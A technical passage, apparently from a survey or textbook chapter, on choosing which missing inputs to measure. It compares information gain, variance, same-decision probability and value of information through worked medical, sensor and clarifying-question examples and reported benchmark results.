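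For a yes-or-no outcome, the information gain and the fall in the variance of the predictions both depend only on the mean prediction after each possible result. If m_j is the mean prediction after measuring x_j, the fall in variance equals the fall in the average of m_j(1 − m_j), and the information gain equals the fall in the average of the entropy H(m_j). Both functions are zero at 0 and 1 and highest at 1/2, but entropy is much steeper near 0 and 1.

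### When the two scores agree

The two scores always give the same ranking if the inputs are jointly normal and the outcome is a linear function of them plus normal noise. A normal distribution with variance v has an entropy of ½ log₂(2πe v), so

I_j = ½ log₂[ (s² + σ²) / (R_j² + σ²) ],

where s is the present spread, R_j the spread left after measuring x_j, and σ² the variance of the noise. The remaining spread is the same for every result, so the input with the smallest R_j has the largest information gain.

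The two scores can still rank tests differently when each is divided by the test's cost. Suppose the present spread is 5, the noise is negligible, and one test would reduce the spread to 3 and another to 4. The first test reduces the spread by 2 and gains 0.74 bits of information, while the second reduces it by 1 and gains 0.32 bits. If the first test costs 2.2 times as much as the second, it gains more information per unit of cost (0.33 against 0.32 bits) but reduces the spread less per unit of cost (0.91 against 1).

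### When they disagree

Suppose a patient's mean risk is 10% and the clinic can afford only one of two tests. An exclusion test would identify the half of such patients who have no risk, and a detection test would identify the 10% whose risk is 46%.

| Test | Mean prediction afterwards | Fall in variance | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | 0% or 20%, equally likely | 100 | 0.108 bits |
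| Detection | 46% with probability 0.1, otherwise 6% | 144 | 0.075 bits |

Variance ranks the detection test higher because it gives most weight to large changes in percentage points. Information gain ranks the exclusion test higher because log loss gives a lot of weight to certainty. As with the measures of spread, the choice between them depends on which errors the clinic most wants to avoid.

With more than two classes, an input can also score well on information gain by ruling out a class that was already unlikely. *Stochastic Encodings for Active Feature Acquisition* (Norcliffe, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares class probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% with probabilities of 70%, 15% and 15%. The entropy is lower in the first case (1 bit against 1.18), but a guess at the most likely class would be right more often in the second. The sum of the classes' variances is lower in the second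 case (0.465 against 0.5), but it would be higher than in the first (0.56 against 0.5) if the second case's probabilities were 60%, 20% and 20%.

### EDDI

*EDDI* (Ma, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2019; first posted in 2018) uses a neural network to choose inputs by information gain. Later papers still use the system for comparison.

EDDI is built on a variational autoencoder that accepts any set of observed inputs. This partial autoencoder multiplies each observed value by a learned vector that identifies the input, passes each result through a small network and adds up the outputs. The sum has the same length however many inputs are known. A second network turns this sum into a normal distribution for the latent code, z. EDDI treats the outcome as one more missing entry, so it has no separate predictor.

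Its reward is the information gain, written as the expected *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, D, between the outcome's distributions after and before the measurement. This divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. It is hard to calculate for the outcome, because the outcome's distribution is an average over all the plausible codes. Ma and colleagues therefore move the calculation to the codes:

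I_j = E[ D( p(z | x_O, x_j) ‖ p(z | x_O) ) ] − E[ D( p(z | x_O, x_j, y) ‖ p(z | x_O, y) ) ].

The first term is the information that x_j would give about the code. The second is the information it would still give if we already knew the outcome, y. The difference is the information x_j would give about the outcome. The equation is exact because, in this model, x_j and the outcome are related only through the code.

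For example, let z have variance 1, and let the candidate and the outcome each equal z plus independent noise with variance 1. Measuring the candidate halves the variance of z, a gain of 0.5 bits. If the outcome is already known, the variance falls only from 1/2 to 1/3, a gain of 0.29 bits. The difference is 0.21 bits, which matches the direct formula for two normal quantities with a correlation of 0.5.

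The encoder gives a normal distribution for the code, and the divergence between two normal distributions has a simple formula. The computer therefore only has to draw values of the candidate and the outcome. But the encoder's distributions are approximations, and their errors may not cancel in the subtraction.

Ma and colleagues compared EDDI with measuring the inputs in random order and with the best single order for all test cases. They combined each strategy with four versions of the autoencoder and ranked the 12 combinations by prediction error over the whole sequence of measurements. The table shows the average ranks for the best version, where lower is better.

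| Task | EDDI | Single order | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six public datasets | 5.08 | 5.20 | 7.77 |
| Deaths among 21,139 intensive-care patients | 4.39 | 5.39 | 6.18 |
| 139 laboratory results of 9,971 people, from a questionnaire | 4.80 | 5.17 | 5.30 |

On the public datasets, using one good order for every case achieved nearly all of the improvement over random order. Adapting the order to each case helped more in intensive care. EDDI was about a thousand times faster than an earlier linear method, taking 2.6 seconds per case instead of 2,747.

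### An input that only tells which other input matters

Like the expected remaining spread, information gain scores each measurement as if it were the last. Norcliffe and colleagues illustrate the problem using an example with d yes-or-no inputs and an *indicator*, a number from 1 to d. The outcome equals the input that the indicator points to. The inputs and the indicator are all independent, and each is equally likely to take any of its possible values.

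The best strategy is to measure the indicator and then the input it points to, which takes two measurements. But the indicator alone gives no information about the outcome, since the predicted probability stays at 50% and the spread at 0.5 whatever its value. Each yes-or-no input scores slightly higher because it has a small chance of being the one the indicator points to. A *greedy* system, which always takes the best next step, therefore measures one of those inputs first and needs 3 − 1/d measurements on average, or 2.9 when d is 10.

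A system that plans ahead has to consider what it would measure after each possible result. With 25 yes-or-no tests, each positive, negative or not yet done, a patient's record has 3²⁵, or about 847 billion, possible states. Aronsson and colleagues note that finding the best plan is intractable in general, even if all the probabilities are known.

The greedy strategy achieves at least 63% of the best possible benefit under *adaptive submodularity*, a precise version of diminishing returns, where no input becomes more useful after others are known. The indicator violates this condition because its information gain rises from zero once another input is known. The fall in entropy can violate the condition even when the inputs are independent given the outcome.

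### Scoring an input across many completions

One remedy is to fill in all the other missing inputs at random, calculate the candidate's information gain as if those values were known, and average over many completions. With ten yes-or-no inputs, the indicator then scores 0.92 bits and each of the others 0.1, so the system measures the indicator first. Norcliffe and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal for the indicator problem.

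Aronsson and colleagues call this kind of averaging naive because it ignores the cost of the other inputs. It can also fail when inputs overlap. If two tests always give the same result, neither adds information once the other is known, so both score zero even if they are the best tests available.

Norcliffe and colleagues consider the averaged information gain too hard to compute and use a different score in their system, SEFA. A separate small network represents each input, observed or missing, by a distribution over a few latent numbers. SEFA draws many full sets of these numbers and calculates how sensitive each class's predicted probability is to each input's numbers. An input's score is its average share of the total sensitivity. Likely classes get more weight, so that SEFA does not use measurements to rule out unlikely ones.

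They tested SEFA on three artificial tasks in which the sign of one input determined which of ten others mattered. The table shows how many measurements each method made before it had all the relevant inputs. The optimal number follows from how the tasks were built.

| Method | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| SEFA | 4.02 | 4.10 | 5.08 |
| DIME (greedy information gain) | 4.08 | 4.58 | 5.67 |
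| Single order for all cases | 6.01 | 6.00 | 8.00 |
| EDDI | 9.20 | 9.21 | 9.79 |
| Random order | 9.48 | 9.50 | 9.99 |

DIME, which trains a network to estimate the information gain directly, came close to the optimum although it does not plan ahead. EDDI was barely better than random order, so its main fault here was poor estimation of the information gain rather than the greedy rule. SEFA's advantage on real data was modest. When classifying Californian districts by house price, it averaged 67.6% accuracy over the sequence of measurements, against 66.1% for DIME, 65.8% for a single order and 41.2% for EDDI.

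### Greedy and non-greedy methods compared

*AFABench* (Schütz, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is a common test for these methods, though it did not include SEFA. All the methods used the same predictor, so that differences in results would come from the choice of inputs.

In one of their artificial datasets, greedy choices waste many more measurements than in the indicator example. A *context* input determines which of several blocks of ten inputs is informative, but gives no information about the class by itself. With five blocks and no noise, greedy information gain needs 8.9 measurements on average to identify the class, while the best strategy needs 3.25. The gap grows with the number of blocks.

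Even so, the greedy methods were often among the best across the benchmark. AACO, which searches for useful sets of inputs by looking at similar past cases, beat them on the context dataset, on data from a clinical trial and on pictures of clothing. *Reinforcement learning* methods, which learn a strategy by trial and error, can in principle plan many steps ahead, but their results varied widely between runs. Only one of them regularly measured the context input, and it didn't always measure it first. On three datasets, including one on diabetes, measuring the same inputs for every case did about as well as any adaptive method when all cases had the same budget.

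Schütz and colleagues found that EDDI was not much worse than the other greedy methods, perhaps because they tuned its autoencoder or used different datasets. Its poor results in the SEFA experiments are therefore weak evidence against information gain. Schütz and colleagues conclude that planning ahead helps little on many real datasets, and that greedy methods are a strong alternative because they train much faster.

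### Tests that few past patients had

Estimates of information gain can also be too low for rare tests. Kobayashi, Madaan and Joshi (2026), in *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Policies with Tabular Foundation Models*, give the example of Alzheimer's disease, where doctors take spinal fluid samples mainly from high-risk patients. A foundation model has few records from which to learn what the results mean, so its predictions after such a test are cautious, which lowers the estimated gain.

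Suppose a patient has a 50% risk, which is 1 bit of entropy. Either result of a blood test with thousands of past records would make one of the two outcomes 80% likely. A spinal fluid test has only two past records for each result, and the outcome matched the result in all of them. With a uniform prior on the probability of a match for each result, the model gives the matching outcome a probability of 75%.

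| Test | Entropy of the prediction | Part due to doubt about the probability | Entropy without that part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | 0.72 bits | practically zero | 0.72 bits |
| Spinal fluid | 0.81 bits | 0.15 bits | 0.66 bits |

The blood test looks better if we compare the tests by the entropy of the prediction, but the spinal fluid test looks better if we first subtract the uncertainty that more records would resolve. Kobayashi and colleagues prove that total entropy undervalues a testing strategy by exactly the amount of this uncertainty. They also prove that using total entropy can lead to a worse choice only if the best strategy ends in states with more of this uncertainty than the chosen strategy does.

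Their correction estimates the remaining entropy by drawing many plausible versions of the true probabilities and averaging their entropies. On artificial data, this raised the share of correctly ranked pairs of strategies by at most about 2 percentage points, mostly when many past values were missing. On real data, including a sepsis prediction task, it reduced the error in the estimated values but did not improve the rankings.

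The correction suits a hospital choosing a strategy for years of use, during which records will accumulate, but is less suitable for a doctor who has to rely on today's model. The expected log loss of that model's prediction is the total entropy, which is 0.81 bits after the spinal fluid test, so the blood test is the better choice for today's patient.

The same problem affects variances, so a modeller who adds an ensemble's variance to the variance of the completions will also undervalue rare tests.

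Kobayashi, Jing and colleagues (*Learning-To-Measure*, 2026, first posted in 2025) try to avoid unreliable estimates by training one network on many different tasks with missing data. Given a table of past records from a new task and a patient's observed inputs, the network returns a prediction and the next input to measure, without retraining. Its advantage over models trained separately for each task was largest when labelled records were few and many values were missing. A version trained to minimize the loss after two measurements did better than the greedy version, which was trained to minimize it after one, on 200 artificial tasks, including tasks where pairs of inputs were useful only together. The method assumes that past values are missing at random and that every input was sometimes measured in patients like the present one.

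### Choosing a clarifying question

A chatbot that receives an ambiguous request has a similar choice. The missing input is what the user means, and each question the chatbot could ask is a possible measurement. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model both to sample possible meanings and to predict how the user would answer each question.

One example of the method is a guessing game about a famous person. The model lists candidates, discards those that contradict earlier answers, and gives the rest equal weight. It then proposes questions and estimates the probability of each answer for every candidate. A question's information gain is the current entropy of its answer minus the average entropy the answer would still have if the person were known.

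| Question | Entropy of the answer | Average entropy if the person is known | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Antarctica? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Prefers thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

The answer to the question about metal is hard to predict, but it would remain hard to predict even if the chatbot knew who the person was, so asking the question would hardly narrow the list. In tests of the game with several language models, choosing questions this way raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over simply asking the model for its next question.

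The method depends on a good sample of possible meanings. Choudhury and colleagues found that language models put too much probability on a few candidates and often suggest ones that earlier answers have ruled out. They therefore ask the model for varied lists and discard candidates that contradict earlier answers. *CLAIM* (2026) instead measures uncertainty from the model's answers to the original request. It groups answers with the same meaning, simulates the user's reply to each possible question, and picks the question that most reduces the entropy of the groups.

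Information gain does not show when to stop asking, or whether an answer would improve what the assistant does. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) also simulates the user's answers, but scores each question by how much the answer would improve the assistant's next action, minus a penalty for asking. The method was tested on household tasks for a simulated user whose preferences the assistant had to discover. The assistant satisfied 56–59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about 6 points better than an assistant that always asked. In a separate question-answering test, the assistant often answered immediately when users could easily correct a wrong answer.

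## Whether the missing inputs could change the decision, and what they are worth

In the A and B example, testing for A is the better choice by both expected remaining spread and information gain. But a doctor who treats patients at a risk of 8% or more should test for B. The patient's mean risk is 4.8%, so the doctor does not treat her without a test.

| Test result | Probability | Mean risk afterwards | Decision |
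|---|---|---|---|
| A absent | 0.5 | 1.8% | Do not treat |
| A present | 0.5 | 7.8% | Do not treat |
| B absent | 0.9 | 4% | Do not treat |
| B present | 0.1 | 12% | Treat |

Testing for A moves the prediction by 3 points whatever the result, but never across the threshold. Testing for B usually moves it by less than a point, but it changes the decision one time in ten.

### The same-decision probability

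The *same-decision probability* is the probability that the present decision would stand if all the missing inputs became known. For a threshold T and a present mean prediction m, it is

SDP = sum over completions of p(x_M | x_O) × [f(x_O, x_M) is on the same side of T as m],

where the square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. A prediction exactly equal to T counts as reaching it.

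Adnan Darwiche and Arthur Choi introduced the measure in 2010 for decisions that rely on noisy sensors. Chen, Choi and Darwiche (2014), in *Algorithms and Applications for the Same-Decision Probability*, give an example with two sensors that both read positive. The operator is 88% sure that the event has happened and acts at 60% or more. Each sensor may be truthful, stuck on positive, or lying (showing the opposite of what it detects). The missing inputs are the two sensors' conditions.

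| Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Probability | Belief in the event | Act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | Truthful | 0.7811 | 90% | Yes |
| Stuck | Truthful | 0.0964 | 82% | Yes |
| Lying | Truthful | 0.0011 | 10% | No |
| Truthful | Stuck | 0.0964 | 90% | Yes |
| Stuck | Stuck | 0.0214 | 50% | No |
| Lying | Stuck | 0.0012 | 10% | No |
| Truthful | Lying | 0.0011 | 90% | Yes |
| Stuck | Lying | 0.0012 | 18% | No |
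| Lying | Lying | 0.0001 | 10% | No |

The operator would still act in four of the nine cases, whose probabilities add up to 97.5%. The other five cases would reverse the decision, and most of their 2.5% comes from the case where both sensors are stuck. The beliefs have a standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points, so their mean is 3.7 standard deviations above the threshold. A normal distribution with this mean and standard deviation would put the chance of a reversal at about 0.01%, roughly 200 times too low.

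This definition covers decisions not to act as well as decisions to act. In the A and B example, the decision not to treat stands if the full-input risk is 1% or 7%, so its same-decision probability is 0.90. From the mean and standard deviation alone, the best guaranteed lower bound on this probability is 0.41, by the one-sided Chebyshev inequality. Assuming a normal distribution would give an estimate of 0.80.

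A modeller who keeps the list of predictions needs neither approximation. They can estimate the same-decision probability directly, as the share of completions whose predictions fall on the same side of the threshold as the mean. If 500 completions all support the same decision, the modeller can be 95% confident that the chance of a reversal is below 0.6%.

### A confident decision can be unstable

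A common rule is to stop gathering information once the prediction is far enough past the threshold. Chen and colleagues show that this distance can be a poor guide to how stable the decision is. They describe two alarm systems, each with four sensors and a 50% threshold. In both, two sensors are positive and the other two are unread.

| System | Present belief | Same-decision probability | Belief if both unread sensors are negative |
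|---|---|---|---|
| Strong sensors | 0.775 | 0.781 | 0.496 |
| Weak sensors | 0.599 | 1 | 0.509 |

The difference comes from the unread sensors. In the system with strong sensors, the odds of the event are 3.45 to 1. A negative reading from one unread sensor would halve the odds, and a negative reading from the other would divide them by 1.75. Together they would bring the odds to 0.99 to 1, just below the threshold. In the system with weak sensors, the odds are only 1.49 to 1, but each negative reading would divide them by just 1.2. Two negative readings would leave the odds at 1.04 to 1, so the alarm stays on whatever the sensors show. The operator therefore has no reason to read them, even though the belief in the event is only 60%.

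The stronger system's instability depends on a tiny margin, since its same-decision probability would also be 1 if the threshold were 49% instead of 50%. Renooij (2018), in *Same-Decision Probability*, analyses how the measure responds to changes in the threshold. Such changes can have a large effect when there are only a few possible predictions. In the A and B example, lowering the treatment threshold from 8% to 7% reduces the same-decision probability from 0.90 to 0.45, because the 7% prediction then leads to treatment. Where doctors disagree about the threshold, the measure is worth calculating for several thresholds.

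### Choosing a measurement by stability

The same-decision probability can also help the modeller choose which input to collect next. For each candidate, the modeller calculates what the probability would be after learning each possible value, then averages the results. After a test for A, the average is still 0.90, because B could reverse the decision one time in ten. After a test for B, it is 1, because the risk is 1% or 7% for a patient without B and 9% or 15% for a patient with B, and A can't change the decision in either case.

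Stability and information gain can also rank sensors differently. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, an alarm goes off when the belief reaches 80%, and the belief is 50% before any reading. One sensor gives a positive or negative reading. The other can also give a neutral reading, which leaves the belief unchanged.

| Sensor to read first | Information gain | Expected same-decision probability |
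|---|---|---|
| Two readings | 0.278 bits | 0.905 |
| Three readings | 0.530 bits | 0.805 |

The three-reading sensor gives almost twice as much information, but the other sensor could often reverse the resulting decision. If the three-reading sensor is neutral, the alarm stays off, but a positive reading from the other sensor would raise the belief to exactly 80% and set off the alarm. This would happen half the time. If the three-reading sensor is positive, the belief rises to 94% and the alarm goes off, but a negative reading from the other sensor would lower the belief to 79%. Reading the two-reading sensor first makes a later reversal less likely.

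In *Optimal Feature Selection for Decision Robustness in Bayesian Networks*, Choi, Darwiche and Van den Broeck describe a conference chair who accepts papers that are at least 60% likely to be of high quality. Two reviewers assess each paper, and an area chair summarizes their reviews. After reading both reviews, the conference chair would accept a paper only if both were positive, but there is time to read only one review or the summary. The summary gives the least information about quality, leaving 0.60 bits of entropy, compared with 0.57 and 0.59 for the reviews. Yet a decision based on the summary agrees with the decision based on both reviews for 92% of papers, compared with 90% for a decision based on either review alone.

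Choi and colleagues note that other researchers have used the measure to evaluate diagnoses from mammograms and to shorten adaptive tests, which choose each question according to the earlier answers. In *Robust Decision Making with the Same-Decision Probability*, Chen applies it to tutoring systems that decide whether to ask a student more questions. These applications use the measure mainly to decide when to stop gathering information.

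### The cost of an exact answer

The exact same-decision probability is very hard to compute in general. The problem is complete for the class PP^PP, which is at least as hard as NP and probably much harder. It is hard partly because there are many completions, and partly because a general probability model may need a long calculation to find the belief for each one. In a *naive Bayes* model, where the inputs are independent given the outcome, finding each belief is easy, but Chen and colleagues prove that the problem is still NP-hard.

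Their algorithm saves time by grouping completions. In a naive Bayes model, each input adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds. In one example, the log-odds (to base 2) start at 0, which is also the threshold. The first of three missing inputs adds 3 if positive and subtracts 2.17 if negative, and each of the others adds or subtracts 1.22. If the first input is positive, the log-odds cannot end below 3 − 2.44 = 0.56. The decision therefore stays the same in all four completions with a positive first input, and the computer can add their total probability without checking each one.

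| Missing inputs | Combinations | Examining every combination | Chen and colleagues' algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 19,683 | 6.2 seconds | 0.09 seconds |
| 20 | 1.6 million | 643 seconds | 0.18 seconds |
| 24 | 16.8 million | over 20 minutes | 0.5 seconds |
| 30 | 1.6 billion | over 20 minutes | 15.5 seconds |

The algorithm is fastest when the current belief is far from the threshold, because it can settle large groups of completions early. Choi and colleagues instead convert the probability model into a circuit, much like those used to compute exact averages of predictions. The computing time is proportional to the size of the circuit, which can be enormous.

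As with exact averages, these results matter less when random completions give a good enough approximation. Exact methods are more useful when even a very rare reversal would be serious. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of a reversal is below 0.01%, a modeller would need about 30,000 random completions with no reversals.

### Hard confidence

Burnett and colleagues, who tested their estimates on the face images, use a closely related measure called *hard confidence*. They assign each completion to its most probable class and weight it by the completion's probability. Hard confidence is the share of the total weight in the class with the most weight. They contrast it with *soft confidence*, the mean predicted probability of the most likely class.

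Suppose every completion gives a positive outcome a probability of 55%. Soft confidence is then 0.55 and hard confidence is 1. The prediction may well be wrong, but no missing input can change it. A system that kept measuring inputs until soft confidence was high would waste every measurement.

Hard confidence often equals the same-decision probability, but not always. Suppose that 60% of the possible completions give a positive outcome a probability of 45%, and the other 40% give it a probability of 95%. The mean is 65%, so the prediction is positive. But the completions at 45% each yield a negative prediction, and they are the majority, so hard confidence is 0.6. The prediction would stay positive after the missing inputs were observed only if the probability turned out to be 95%, so the same-decision probability is 0.4.

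The gap can be much larger. If the probability of a positive outcome is 49% in 95% of completions and 100% in the other 5%, the mean is 51.6% and the prediction is again positive. Hard confidence is 0.95, but the chance that the prediction will stand is only 0.05. An operator who took hard confidence as a measure of the prediction's stability would wrongly think it was unlikely to change.

The operator could instead predict the class that wins the vote. Hard confidence would then give the chance that this prediction will stand, but the prediction would be less accurate. In the example with a mean of 65%, a negative prediction would be wrong 65% of the time. Burnett and colleagues argue that voting is less sensitive to badly calibrated probabilities, which may justify some loss of accuracy if a classifier often overstates its confidence.

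The difference also affects their missing value calibration error. They calculate confidence from the votes but check whether the class with the highest mean probability stays the same, because operators are more likely to use that class and the results are less noisy. For a group of cases like the one with probabilities of 45% and 95%, even a perfect sampler would give a confidence of 0.6, but only 40% of predictions would stay the same, an error of 0.2. The simplest correction is to use the share of completions that agree with the mean prediction as the confidence. When the predictions have a symmetric distribution, the mean and the vote favour the same class, so no correction is needed.

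With two classes, hard confidence also uses a threshold of 50%. No completion in the A and B example comes near 50%, so hard confidence is 1, although the treatment decision has a 10% chance of changing. In an appendix, Burnett and colleagues sketch a version that multiplies each class's probability by the penalty for missing that class, and they leave further work on penalties for the future. Penalizing a missed event 11.5 times as heavily as a false alarm moves the threshold to 8% and hard confidence to 0.9.

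### Which measure came first

Burnett and colleagues (2026) write that, to their knowledge, nobody had "formalized, estimated, or evaluated" the uncertainty from values missing at prediction time in order to help decide whether to collect them. This claim is too broad. Darwiche and Choi defined the probability that a decision would stay the same after further observations in 2010, and by 2014 Chen and colleagues were computing it to decide when to stop collecting information. Burnett and colleagues cite neither paper.

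*What to Expect of Classifiers?* (2019) had already made the connection with missing inputs. It studies a classifier's average output over its missing inputs. If the classifier returns 1 when a probability exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, this average is the same-decision probability, and the paper uses the equivalence to prove that such averages are hard to compute.

Burnett and colleagues add a direct estimator that can work with an existing image classifier. The earlier algorithms need an explicit probability model with discrete inputs, which is of little use for a photograph. Their calibration error also seems to be new. Chen and colleagues calculated stability from their models but did not test whether real decisions changed as often as the models predicted.

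### What a changed decision is worth

The same-decision probability measures how likely the decision is to stay the same, but not how much would be gained by changing it. In the alarm system with strong sensors, there is a 22% chance that reading the remaining sensors would lower the belief from 77.5% to 49.6% and turn off the alarm. But 49.6% is so close to the 50% threshold that it makes almost no difference whether the alarm is on.

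The *value of information*, which Ronald Howard introduced in 1966, takes account of the stakes. It is the expected gain in utility from deciding after a measurement and not before it. If u(a, Y) is the utility of action a when the outcome is Y, the value of measuring x_j is

V_j = E[ max over a of E[u(a, Y) | x_O, x_j] | x_O ] − max over a of E[u(a, Y) | x_O].

The first term is the expected utility of choosing the best action for each possible result, and the second is the expected utility of choosing now. If the probabilities are correct, the value cannot be negative, because the decision maker can always ignore the result. When utility is measured in money, Goda interprets the value of perfect information as the amount that a decision maker who cares only about the average return would be willing to pay for it.

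Suppose the treatment in the A and B example always prevents the event, but its side effects are as bad as an 8% risk of the event. Treating a patient then gives a benefit equal to her risk minus 8 percentage points, and not treating her gives 0, so 8% is the right threshold. Without any tests, treating the patient would give 4.8 − 8 = −3.2 percentage points, so the doctor does not treat her and the benefit is 0.

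| Inputs measured | When the doctor treats | Value in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| A | Never | 0 |
| B | B present, mean risk 12% | 0.1 × (12 − 8) = 0.4 |
| A and B | Risk of 9% or 15% | 0.05 × (9 − 8) + 0.05 × (15 − 8) = 0.4 |

Testing 1,000 such patients for B would find about 100 who have it. Treating them would prevent 12 events but cause side effects as bad as 8 events, for a net gain of 4. The test is worth doing if testing 1,000 patients does less harm than 4 events. Testing for A would add nothing, although it would remove more of the spread.

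The value of a test is the probability that it changes the decision multiplied by the average gain when it does. For B this is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. Stability measures only the probability of a change, not the gain, so choosing tests by stability can mean picking one that is worth much less than another.

In the example with the two-reading and three-reading sensors, choosing the sensor with the higher expected same-decision probability means choosing the two-reading one, which is worth nothing on its own. Choosing by information gain selects the three-reading sensor, which is the better choice. To see this, let the benefit of setting off the alarm be the belief minus 80 percentage points. A positive result from the two-reading sensor brings the belief to exactly 80%, where setting off the alarm is no better than leaving it off, so the sensor adds no value. The three-reading sensor is positive 40%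 of the time and then raises the belief to 93.75%, so its value is 0.4 × 13.75 = 5.5 points. Reading both sensors is worth 5.6 points.

Stability works better in the conference example. If the benefit of accepting a paper is its probability of being good minus 60 percentage points, each review alone is worth nothing and the area chair's summary is worth 0.16 points. The summary is therefore the best single choice on both measures. But reading both reviews is worth 2.4 points, 15 times as much, and the 92% agreement figure does not show this.

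### Arguments for reporting stability anyway

Chen and colleagues defend stability with two investment problems. A venture capital firm can put $5 million into a startup or leave it in the bank, where it would earn $500,000. The firm can first find out whether the founders have a good idea and whether the competitors are doing well. Without this information, the firm would choose the bank in both problems, and the information is worth $680,000 in both.

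| | Ordinary startup | Long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the firm stays with the bank | 60% | 99% |
| Average gain if it invests instead | $1.7 million | $68 million |
| Value of the information | $680,000 | $680,000 |

If the information cost $500,000, it would be worth buying in both cases on average. With the long shot, though, the information would leave the firm's decision unchanged 99% of the time, and a small firm might run out of money before finding a startup worth backing. This difference shows up in the same-decision probability but not in the average gain.

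Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the problem disappears if the utility includes the firm's attitude to risk. Under a utility that gives less weight to each extra dollar, a 1% chance of $68 million is worth less than a 40% chance of $1.7 million. The argument is therefore more a reason not to measure utility in dollars than an objection to the value of information. Reporting the probability that the decision will change alongside the value of information still helps when nobody has worked out how much risk is acceptable.

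A treatment threshold already contains much of the information needed to value a test. This weakens another argument for stability, which is that utilities are hard to specify whereas a doctor may already have a threshold. A doctor who treats at 8% risk is willing to treat 92 people who would not have had the event in order to treat 8 who would. With two possible actions and a yes-or-no outcome, this ratio is enough to rank tests of equal cost by value. The doctor needs further judgements only to decide whether the best test is worth its cost.

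Calculating the value of information one test at a time can miss tests that are useful only in combination, as the greedy scores can. The patient whose risk is 10% if two tests agree and 2% if they disagree has a mean risk of 6%. Either test alone leaves that mean unchanged, so it is worth nothing to a doctor with an 8% threshold. Both tests together are worth 0.5 × (10 − 8) = 1 point. Calculating the value of all the missing inputs at once shows whether there is anything to find, and no input or group of inputs can be worth more than that total.

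### Calculating the value from the spread

For a normal distribution, the value depends only on the mean, the standard deviation and the threshold. Let m be the present mean prediction, T the threshold and σ the standard deviation of what the mean prediction will be after the measurement. If z = |m − T|/σ is the distance to the threshold in standard deviations, the value is

V = σ[φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z))].

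Here φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ(z) is the probability of a value below z. When the measurement reveals all the missing inputs, σ is the spread.

In the A and B example, the mean is 3.2 points below the threshold and the spread is 3.84 points, so z is 0.83. The formula gives a value of 0.44 for measuring both inputs, close to the true 0.40. This agreement is partly luck, because the normal distribution doubles the true probability of a reversal but understates the average gain when one happens.

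The formula fails for the separate tests. The standard deviation of the mean prediction after a test is 3 points for A and 2.4 points for B.

| Inputs measured | σ | Value by the normal formula | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.22 | 0 |
| B | 2.4 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| A and B | 3.84 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

Under the formula, test A looks twice as valuable as test B, but test A is worthless. Each test has only two possible results, so a normal distribution fits the predictions poorly. The formula can therefore rank the individual tests wrongly even when its total is accurate.

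Even when the shape is unknown, the mean and spread limit how much the missing inputs can be worth. Let X be the full-input prediction and let d be the distance from the mean to a threshold above it. The benefit of knowing X is X − T when X is above T and zero otherwise, which equals half of |X − T| + (X − T). The average of X − T is −d, and the average of |X − T| is at most the square root of the average of (X − T)², which is √(s² + d²). The value is therefore at most

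½(√(s² + d²) − d).

The same limit applies by symmetry when the mean is above the threshold. For A and B, it is ½(√(14.76 + 10.24) − 3.2) = 0.9 points. If the harm or expense of testing a patient exceeds this limit, the doctor can rule out both tests without knowing the shape of the distribution.

| Distance to the threshold in spreads | Same-decision probability, normal | Value, normal | Largest possible value, any shape |
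|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.40 × spread | 0.50 × spread |
| 1 | 84% | 0.083 × spread | 0.21 × spread |
| 2 | 97.7% | 0.0085 × spread | 0.12 × spread |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.0004 × spread | 0.08 × spread |

The shape of the prediction distribution has little effect on the value of the missing inputs when the mean is at the decision threshold, but the effect grows quickly as the mean moves away. When the mean is three standard deviations from the threshold, the largest value possible for that mean and standard deviation is about 200 times the value under a normal distribution. Almost all the value then comes from rare predictions far from the mean, and the standard deviation gives little information about those.

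The spread is enough when the predictions are close to normal. The value rises with σ, so among tests of equal cost, the one that removes the most variance is the most valuable. For the patient with 20 untested conditions, each with probability 0.5 and each adding 1 point to her risk, the normal formula values testing all 20 at 0.093 if her mean risk is 3 points below the threshold. The true value is 0.086. The spread is also enough when the largest possible value is less than the cost of measuring, as it would be for A and B at any cost above 0.9 points.

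In other cases, the modeller can estimate the value from the same random completions. For a doctor who would not treat the patient now, the value of all the missing inputs is the average amount by which the predictions exceed 8%, counting predictions below 8% as zero. In the A and B example, the standard error of this estimate with 500 completions is 0.07 points, small enough to distinguish the true value of 0.40 from zero. Valuing one test requires the mean prediction for each of its possible results, so valuing a continuous measurement takes the same two levels of draws as estimating the expected remaining spread.
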